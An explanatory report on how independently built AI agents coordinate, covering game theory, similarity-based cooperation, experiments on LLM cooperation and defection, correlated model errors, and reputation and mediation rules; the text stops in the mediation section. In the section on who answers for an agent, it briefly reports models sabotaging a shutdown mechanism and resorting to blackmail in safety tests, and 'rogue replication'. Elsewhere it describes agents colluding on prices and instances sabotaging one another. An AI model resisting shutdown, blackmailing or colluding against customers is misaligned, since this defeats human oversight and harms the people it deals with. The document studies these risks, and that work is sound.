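# Coordination among independently built AI systems: incentives, verification and security compared with human institutions

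## Separately built AI agents and the problem of coordinating them

An AI agent is a program, built around a trained model, that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account. Organisations are deploying agents quickly, and one organisation's agents have begun to deal with those of its suppliers and customers. Often no one has authority over both sides. People in that position rely on reputation, contracts, courts, audits and treaties. How much of this would work between AI agents is an open question, which researchers are trying to answer using game theory, economics, law and computer security.

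Suppose a small importer needs a forty-page supply contract translated from Korean. Its purchasing agent, which runs on one developer's model, finds a translation agent on an online marketplace. Another firm operates the translation agent on a rival developer's model, and the two agents agree on a price of $60. Neither agent can read the other's instructions, inspect its model or command it. The translation agent could deliver careless work that looks fine to anyone who can't read Korean, and the purchasing agent could make up an excuse not to pay.

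Some agents are deliberately designed to work together without seeing each other's internals. Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a common message format, so that agents from different vendors could work together. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* describes agents that collaborate "even when they don't share memory, tools and context". IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this opacity as a privacy benefit, since a firm's agent can deal with outsiders without exposing its internal memory or proprietary logic. The opacity also prevents those outsiders from inspecting the agent.

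Other companies are building payment systems for agents. Mastercard launched a service for transactions between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other. These launches are little evidence of how much agents use the services. At a developers' event in Abu Dhabi, agents bought coffee and paid each other for services, and the day's transactions totaled just over $1,000, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026).

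The importer's deal is therefore an early case and not yet typical. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose, even internally, and that customer-facing agents mostly have narrow duties such as processing documents. They also noticed that consumers' own agents were starting to appear as "users" of company services, so separately built agents can interact without either side having planned it.

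There is also no protocol yet for deciding who gets a resource that many agents want. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts the existing protocols by what they cover. The Model Context Protocol covers whether an agent can reach a resource, x402 whether it can pay, and ERC-8004 whether it is who it claims to be and has behaved well. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of agents competing for a resource, in which two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The paper proposes that the assistants bid, and that the one that yields receive compensation it can spend on a request its user cares about more.

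### Models, instances, agents and principals

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A model can have hundreds of billions of them. Two systems with different weights are different models.

A model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it needs other software to act in the world. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. An agent is the model together with the software, memory, tools and instructions that let it act. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define an agent in much the same way and add the notion of an instance, which is one running copy of an agent for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They compare it to a process on a computer, which is one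 of possibly many simultaneous runs of the same program. The translation firm might have three hundred instances working in the same minute, all on identical weights, each with access only to its own customer's document.

The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that may be held responsible for what it does. In the example, the principals are the importer and the translation firm, not the two model developers, although a court might still find the developers partly responsible.

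A principal can be badly placed to judge how well its own agent performs, let alone the other side's. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes and then traded without human approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, whose deals were not carried out, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or by a smaller, weaker model, Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Their failure to notice the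 gap seems more worrying than its size, which may not carry over to a harder market because the participants were volunteers from one company trading among colleagues.

### When two AIs count as the same

There are at least six ways to decide whether two AIs count as separately built, and they can give different answers for the same pair.

| Sense | Two actions come from the same AI if | How it can part from the other senses |
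|---|---|---|
| Weights | exactly the same set of numbers produced both | a copy with a little extra training already counts as different |
| Pretraining run | both models descend from the same initial round of training | two firms that adapt one downloadable model remain "the same" |
| Context | both follow from the same text in the model's input | models from two developers can take turns in one conversation |
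| Memory | both processes could read the same stored notes | separate sessions of an agent can share a notebook |
| Reward | training scored them together | two instances can solve halves of a problem and get one joint score |
| Role in training | training put both in the same kind of situation | one model can play both debaters and the judge, and the judge's role differs |

The position of a request in a model's context also matters when the checker should be independent of the author. Suppose a model writes some code, and a request to check it for security flaws is then added at the end of the same text. While checking the code, the model can draw on its internal state from writing it. If the request goes before the text instead, the model recomputes everything after it, and the two stages share words but no internal state.

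Shared training, shared memory and shared reward raise different worries. Models with a common training history may have learned the same flaw or unwanted aim, and may more easily exchange signals that a human reader would miss. Shared memory makes it possible for instances to form a shared plan, while shared reward gives them a reason to help each other.

From here on, "different models" means models with different weights. Independent AI systems are agents with different weights that different parties built or run, where none of those parties has authority over the others. Anthropic's market shows why both conditions are needed. In the run that counted, every agent had the weights of Opus 4.5, though the agents still haggled with one another because each had its own principal's instructions. In the mixed runs the weights differed, but one company had made both models and could have closed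 the market at any moment. Neither was a market of independent systems. Two firms that adapt the same downloadable model do meet the definition, even though their agents share most of their training history. How similar models from entirely separate training runs are has to be measured.

### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, whether or not the parties' interests conflict. For example, a purchasing agent and a translation agent may need to use the same file format. Any shared format would serve both equally well, so they can settle the choice with one message.

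Cooperation is harder because it means acting for joint benefit when each party would gain by doing otherwise. For example, the translation agent cooperates when it works carefully even though it could collect the same $60 for less effort.

Collusion is coordination among some parties at the expense of outsiders or against the rules they are under. If the agents of several translation firms all held their price at $90, importers would pay for it. This has precedents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review work in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, in laboratory games and also in real markets. Seen from inside the group, a cartel is an act of cooperation, because every member gives up the profit from undercutting the rest. Training that makes agents better at one could well make them better at the other. (The word implies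 nothing about intent. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and that is the sensible way to read it.)

The standard model of the cooperation problem is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to inform on the other. The table below applies it to the translation job, assuming each agent must choose before it learns what the other has done. The first number in each cell is the purchasing side's gain, and the second is the translation side's.

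| | Translation agent works carefully | Translation agent works carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Purchasing agent withholds payment** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the purchasing agent pays, the translation side gets 2 for careful work and 3 for careless work. If the purchasing agent withholds payment, the translation side gets 0 for careful work and 1 for careless work. Careless work therefore earns it one point more either way. The purchasing agent has the same incentive to withhold payment, so both defect, meaning they take the selfish option, and each gets 1 when it could have had 2. A situation where each party does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, is called a social dilemma.

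In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a party that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either party can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. The two remaining cells are not equilibria either, since the party getting 0 can get 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it has the lowest combined payoff of the four cells.

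Two agents choosing a file format might each gain 2 if their formats match and nothing if they don't. Every match is then an equilibrium, and the agents only have to pick one, so a single message is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a message alone achieves nothing, because a promise to work carefully doesn't change any of the eight payoffs. For the agents to cooperate, something has to change the payoffs, or the agents have to care about something the payoffs leave out.

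That last possibility is a real one with AI. The table shows what the principals stand to gain, and an agent will follow it only if its training and instructions have made it pursue those gains. Hadfield and Koh stress that although developers build agents by optimisation, nobody can be sure what the finished agent is optimising. They cite one group of researchers who found that language models behave much like textbook maximisers of expected utility, and another who dispute that the models have stable preferences at all. A payoff table is therefore a better guide to the principals' incentives than to what a given model will do.

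### Who answers for the agent

Much depends on whether there is somebody behind the agent to hold to account.

In the ordinary commercial case, someone can be held responsible for an agent's work. If the translation is worthless, the importer can complain to the translation firm and, if necessary, sue it. Chan and colleagues point out that the agent is not a legal entity, and they propose ways of tying it to a verified person or company, as a number plate ties a car to its owner. Some businesses already assign responsibility through their own rules. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* reports that the bank Wells Fargo makes customers responsible for agents that act on their behalf. Holding customers responsible will not always be easy. Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and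 an agent given an instruction as loose as "go make $1 million" could do many things that nobody foresaw.

The other, more speculative case involves advanced AIs that pursue their own goals, with no principal who directs them or could be held liable for their actions. Reid and colleagues include a version of this in their list of failure modes, "rogue replication", in which an agent gains the ability to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The limited evidence comes from safety tests. Hadfield and Koh mention tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were planning to shut it down. Behaviour in a staged test falls far short of showing that an AI has a stable goal across situations, but it is enough to make the case worth considering.

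Even when an agent has a principal, an investigator may identify the agent at fault but fail to trace it to anyone, for instance because several parties shared the same credentials. For the victim, this is about as bad as the agent having no principal.

A fine on the translation firm gives the firm a reason to repair or replace its agent, whether or not the agent itself responds to the fine. When no person or firm is responsible for the AI, a sanction can work only if the AI has something to lose and the prospect of losing it changes what the AI does.

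### Institutions and the people they assume

An institution is a set of shared rules that shapes how parties deal with one another, with some way of judging and punishing breaches. Two human firms in the importer's position could rely on institutions by signing a contract, paying a deposit, checking each other's reviews, or going to a small-claims court if the deal went wrong. Each of these lowers the defecting party's payoff in the table.

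Hadfield and Koh observe that even simple trade presupposes rules of property, contract and agency, and that merchants, before there were modern regulators, kept records of past conduct and formed clubs that could shut out cheats. All of this, in their words, was "built by and for human agents". It relies on facts about people so familiar that the rules hardly ever mention them:

- **One body and one name.** A person is in one place at a time and is hard to mistake for someone else. States have added to what nature provides: the Qin state imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax people, and Athens let only registered citizens own land or use its courts to enforce contracts.
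- **Costly reproduction.** Nobody can produce a thousand adult copies of themselves by the morning of a vote.
- **Lasting memory.** People remember who cheated them and what they themselves promised, and they cannot choose to forget either.
- **Assets or liberty to lose.** Nearly everyone has money, property, a livelihood or simply their freedom, and a court can take it away.
- **Limited speed.** People negotiate, cheat and run away at roughly the pace at which other people can notice and respond.
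- **Minds enough alike to predict.** A lender who has never met a borrower can still guess fairly well what the borrower wants, what would tempt them and what they would be afraid of.

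## Shared weights: what copies gain and what different models lack

People can deal with strangers partly because human minds are similar enough to predict. AI agents can be far more alike than people, since two of them can run on the same weights. Some researchers therefore expect copies of a model to cooperate easily, perhaps without contracts or courts, but some premises of their argument fail even for copies.

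### The argument that copies cooperate

If the importer's purchasing agent and the translation agent are copies of one model, and copies always choose alike, two of the four cells in the payoff table can't occur. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. An agent that knows this does better by cooperating.

The argument needs five premises:

1. **Same procedure.** Both agents run the same weights with the same settings.
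2. **Same question.** Both receive the same instructions and the same description of the situation.
3. **Little chance.** Models usually pick their words partly at random, so copies choose alike only if the model leans strongly towards one option.
4. **Knowledge.** Each agent has good reason to believe that the other is a copy in the same position.
5. **Evidence counts.** Each agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other's choice, and acts on that evidence.

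Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should act on such evidence. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should take the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so an agent facing a copy should cooperate. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its action causes. Cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, so the agent should defect, and its copy, reasoning the same way, will defect too. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that this question was often seen as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to people. It matters more for agents that may share the module that makes their decisions.

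Two different models, by definition, run different procedures. They might still make the same choice, but each side would need evidence that they will, and neither firm can inspect the other's weights.

Copies of the same model can also fail to coordinate. The purchasing agent decides whether to pay, and the translation agent decides whether to work carefully, so they aren't answering the same question. One of them may also have a note in its context warning that the other firm has cheated before. Their principals may reward different results, or give them extra training that turns them into different models. Kundu and colleagues count two agents as exact copies only if they share the base model, the surrounding software, the instructions and the numerical precision of the stored weights. Different instructions alone can set copies against each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems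 in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of one model sabotaged each other's work after being told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language.

### Cooperation based on partial similarity

Exact copies will be rare in trade, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that partial similarity can be enough for cooperation. In its model, each of two principals submits a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action. Each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A simple policy cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

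In a simple prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 3 if the other cooperates, and gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. Each principal sets a threshold for its policy, which cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both principals set a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the number never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate.

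Now suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally. The gap becomes 0.1. Its own policy cooperates only when the error is at most 0.8, which is 80% of the time, and the other policy cooperates 90% of the time. The principal's average payoff is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9, so cheating lowers its payoff. In the translation example, where mutual cooperation yields 2, the same change leaves its average payoff unchanged.

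In this model, an agent that considers only the causal effects of its choices would still leave its threshold alone, because lowering it would raise the measured difference and make the other side defect more. Agents therefore don't have to treat their own choices as evidence of what the other side will do. But the measured difference has to depend on the agents' real policies, and neither side can be allowed to fake it. The paper suggests that a mediator might supply the measurement, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code.

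With a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side more than the most it could get against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Training agents to cooperate was harder. Neural networks that started from random settings and took turns optimizing against each other generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained networks to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents, the networks reached partial cooperation.

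### How language models respond to a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to being told how similar they are to the other player. They told each of nine models that it was playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and gave it a similarity percentage, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten answers from each model at every step.

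When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the results were:

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80% |
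| GPT 5.4 mini | defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, and fell back to 0% above that |
| GPT-4o | mixed both actions at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

Six of the nine models therefore behaved roughly as the argument about copies predicts. Their written reasoning, which is only a partial guide to what produced a choice, mostly appealed to self-interest and hardly ever to the common good. In some answers, the model treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. On the translation payoffs, cooperating then earns 2 times that probability and defecting always earns 1, so cooperating earns more when the probability is above 50%. In a few answers, the model assumed that a dissimilar player would do the opposite,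 which raises the break-even point to 75%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, so it defected even at 100%.

In a second round with five of the models, the researchers named the test that the score supposedly came from. Some prompts named established benchmarks of knowledge, morality or personality, and others said that the score measured agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude responded even to the random scores. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised them as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

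The models also overestimated their similarity to others. Their answers often differed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. When the researchers calculated the similarity score from the actual rate of agreement, the models nearly always defected and their payoff averaged 1.02, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2. When the models rated the similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high ratings and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

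The models reached this apparent success by believing something false about each other, and a dishonest operator could exploit that belief by presenting a high similarity score and then defecting. Even without dishonesty, if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 mini both learn that they are 90% similar, Gemini will cooperate and GPT will defect. The score may accurately summarize a thousand test questions and still fail to predict this choice.

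The models were mostly small or inexpensive, the games were abstract, and the results depended on the prompt's wording. Claude's odd drop above 80% disappeared when the prompt named a benchmark, and some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

### When every agent does the same thing

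Making the same choice helps when agents need a common file format, but other problems require different choices. Suppose two agents each need one of two identical time slots on a machine, and each gets nothing if they choose the same one. Copies that reason identically will always clash. If each tosses its own coin, they will still clash half the time, whereas two agents with different habits might never clash.

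In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study games of this sort mathematically. They argue that when agents share parameters, learning preserves the symmetry between them and forces them into a particular equilibrium, which is often worse for everyone than another available one.

Anthropic found several cases of such conformity in experiments where all the agents were Claude models. In one, 30 agents started at the same time to build a game together. Each could create a branch, a separately named line of work in the shared code, and 18 picked the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, the researchers asked a group of agents to each make something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar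 failures.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication is more directly relevant to the argument about copies. The agents all settled on the same strategy of cooperating for a while and then cheating, which works only if the others haven't made the same plan. Their choices matched, as the argument implies they should, but they all defected at the same time, which ruined their combined payoff.

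The most extreme failure involved a queue for computing jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the shared weights. Asking more often helps each agent but hurts the rest, so a group of different models might have flooded the queue too. Anthropic ran no mixed groups for comparison. It expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and "won't all be Claudes", but still to behave much more alike than people do.

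Models can also adjust how similar their choices are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates the similarity that agents show by default from the similarity they adopt because it is rewarded. It found that language models make very similar choices by default but, like human subjects, change how similar they are in response to incentives.

### Copies working on one project

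Longer projects test whether copies can divide up work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game, using a shared forum and a shared code repository. The agents in each group all ran on the same model. The researchers counted how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged, and measured how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

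The share of merged changes fell as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply so for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they closed few of them. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

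The agents within each group had the same weights, so sharing weights can't explain the differences between groups. Those differences presumably came from how well each model had learned to work with others. The researchers also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference, and all the games were bad.

Copies did better when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a forum for sharing and reviewing findings. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Copies can differ in this way because each agent's context depends on what it has read and done. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents that each searched an assigned area alone, though it also processed about four times as much text. In the areas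 both methods covered, the cost per flaw was about the same.

### How different separately built models are

Models from different developers may still behave alike. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the models' mistakes, since any two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which mostly offered ten options per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X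 v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Models can share errors more often than random guessing would predict simply because some wrong answers are widely appealing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models to estimate how appealing each wrong answer was. The 38 models they studied still shared modestly more errors than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for pairs whose ordinary writing had the most patterns in common and 0.09 for pairs with the fewest.

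The newest models may be more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival developers, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of r is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. These three are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, which weakens any scheme that relies on several models to check one another. Pairs of leading models from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small, freely downloadable one gave a correlation of only 0.07, so a difference in ability separated the models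 more than a difference in developer did.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. By this measure, different models were considerably less alike than copies, but closer to being copies than to being independent.

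Other evidence points to more variety. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that even pairs of the more accurate models disagreed on 16–38% of questions on one test and 17–32% on another. This is compatible with the findings on shared errors, since two models can disagree often and still tend to make the same mistake when both are wrong.

The evidence from free writing is weaker than it first appeared. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that models from many developers converge on the same few ideas. For example, it said their metaphors about time fell into two main clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found many more clusters, and showed that answers with quite different ideas often passed the original similarity test merely because they answered the same prompt. But they also found that 80.5% of the metaphors about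 time from 15 recent models, built by three companies, compared it to a river. Nobody had collected human answers to the same prompt, so it is hard to say how unusual that is.

### Why separate training produces similar models

Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can pick up the same misconceptions and habits. In a chemistry example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave the energy of a compound per mole, the usual convention, while the answer key gave it per gram. Some apparent errors are faults in the test, as when every model disagrees with an answer key that is wrong.

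Another possible cause is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. Distillation would explain a near-perfect match such as the one between Unicorn and Palmyra, but that is speculation. Later training could also make models more alike, since developers reward similar behaviour. Hossain and colleagues tested one version of this idea by giving three small models further training on preferences, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They did not identify what makes the leading models so similar.

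### Whether similar agents are easier to live with

Researchers disagree about whether a world of similar AIs would be safer than one of varied AIs. Similar agents may find it easier to check facts about one another and may start from the same idea of a fair split, which gives them less to fight over. A method of avoiding conflict that works only when everyone uses it is also easier to introduce among agents of the same design.

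The same features can also do harm. An agent that can prove it will keep a promise may also be able to prove it will carry out a threat, and agents that cooperate easily may collude against their customers. A flaw in one copy is probably present in the others, so a single failure could spread through the whole population.

Developers and principals can give models different goals after the initial training. A buyer can tune or instruct its agent to bargain for a low price, and a seller can do the same for a high price. This changes what the agents pursue but may leave most of their shared knowledge and blind spots in place, so two such agents could cheat each other and still overlook the same fraud.

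Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it varies with the task as well as the pair of models. Two models can answer chemistry questions almost identically and still choose opposite actions in a prisoner's dilemma, so a high score for general similarity is a poor reason to trust a particular agent with a payment. Two models' opinions also shouldn't be counted as independent just because the models come from different developers.

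## Incentives: why capable agents defect and which rules change that

Similarity between agents is an unreliable reason to expect cooperation, so they need another one. A translation agent that reasons well will notice that its principal gains more from careless work, and better reasoning doesn't change the payoffs.

### More reasoning, less cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game to test how reasoning affects cooperation. Each of four players either keeps some money or puts it into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among the players. A player gets back only half of what it puts in, so keeping the money always pays more, but everyone doubles their money if everyone contributes. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when the researchers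 had it work through fifteen reasoning steps first.

They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
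| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | the same model with extended thinking: 96 |

GPT-4o and o1 probably differ in more than their reasoning. The Claude row is a cleaner comparison because it covers the same model with and without extended thinking, which made little difference to cooperation. How much reasoning lowers cooperation seems to depend on the model.

When groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Principals who each pick the model that does best against its partners could therefore all end up earning less.

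In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a 15-round game. In each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group whose members couldn't, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The prompts set no goal, yet o1-mini justified one decision by writing that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Another reasoning model, o3-mini at its medium setting, consistently contributed about 11 tokens and never free-rode.

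Reasoning helps an agent find the action that best serves its goal. If the goal is to maximize its own points in a single round, that action is defection. By the same logic, a capable agent should cooperate once cooperation earns it more points. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report roughly this pattern in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Their reasoning models withheld cooperation when nothing would reward it later and cooperated when their reputation was at stake, whereas chat models often cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. However, two of the chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick, never cooperated without a reputation system, so the contrast isn't clean.

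Among newer models, the gap may have closed because models without reasoning now defect too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that recent models almost always defected in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

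Other recent experiments found the opposite. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated more than people did in both conditions, and Qwen cooperated in every round. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players pay into a fund that protects all of them against a possible loss. Most of its five models paid roughly their fair share even when there was no risk of loss. When asked separately, several models correctly ranked the two choices by what they earned, but they still contributed the same amount.

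These studies used different models, games and prompts, so it's hard to say which result is typical. CoopEval prompted each model to maximise its own points, which may explain part of the difference. In any case, unconditional cooperation is a weak basis for trade, because a counterpart that discovers the habit can cheat the agent every time.

### Repetition

Some rules make cooperation the better choice even for agents that care only about their own points. A one-sided promise isn't enough, because if the translation agent irrevocably commits to careful work, the purchasing agent still gains a point by withholding payment. Tewolde and colleagues compared four rules that can work: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the translation example, so that example can illustrate each rule.

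Suppose the importer keeps using the same translation agent, and after each job there is a chance δ (delta) of another. Both agents follow a "grim trigger" strategy: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. If neither cheats, each gets 2 per job. An agent that cheats gets 3 once and 1 per job from then on, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 on every later job. The expected number of later jobs is

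δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ).

Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 1/2. The threat is believable because once each side expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

The threat of later punishment can deter cheating only if the agents don't know which job will be their last. If both know that the tenth job is the last, cheating on it can't be punished later, so both cheat. Behaviour on the ninth job then has no effect on the tenth, so both cheat on the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. The agents must also look ahead. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that short-sighted methods should generally fail to reach cooperation that depends on later rewards.

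Permanent punishment also means that one mistake, such as a corrupted file, could end a good relationship. A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. It did very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

### Reputation among changing partners

Now suppose the importer uses a different translation agent for every job. The same calculation works if each new partner can see how an agent treated earlier partners and refuses to cooperate with anyone who has cheated. In this case, δ becomes the chance of another job with any partner.

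The difficulty is getting agents to punish cheats. Suppose the purchasing agent deals with a translation agent known for careless work. It earns 1 by withholding payment and 0 by paying. But if its record shows only that it withheld payment, later partners will take it for a cheat, and it will lose 1 on every later job. At δ = 0.8 it can expect four later jobs, so it does better to pay the cheat and keep its record clean. Such an agent is a second-order free rider, which cooperates but leaves others to bear the burden of punishing cheats. If every agent does the same, nobody punishes cheats and cheating becomes profitable again.

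One remedy is a rule under which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. An agent can then withhold payment from a known cheat without harming its own standing. To apply the rule, though, an agent needs to know whom its partner has dealt with, whom those agents had dealt with before that, and so on.

Some models may be less willing to punish than people are. Li and Shirado found that in 98% of trials GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had wronged a third party, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59%. Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment in the Claude and DeepSeek models. In the game Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people had done the reverse. Human communities rely a good deal on bystanders who take the trouble to punish cheats, and agents built on such models might not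 do so.

### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that follows a public rule to act for any agent that hands over its decision. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent now has three options. The purchasing side's payoff is again listed first.

| | Translation agent delegates | Works carefully | Works carelessly |
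|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Pays** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Withholds payment** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents delegate, each gets 2. An agent that switches alone gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating also earns at least as much as either alternative whatever the other agent does, so an agent can safely delegate without predicting the other's choice.

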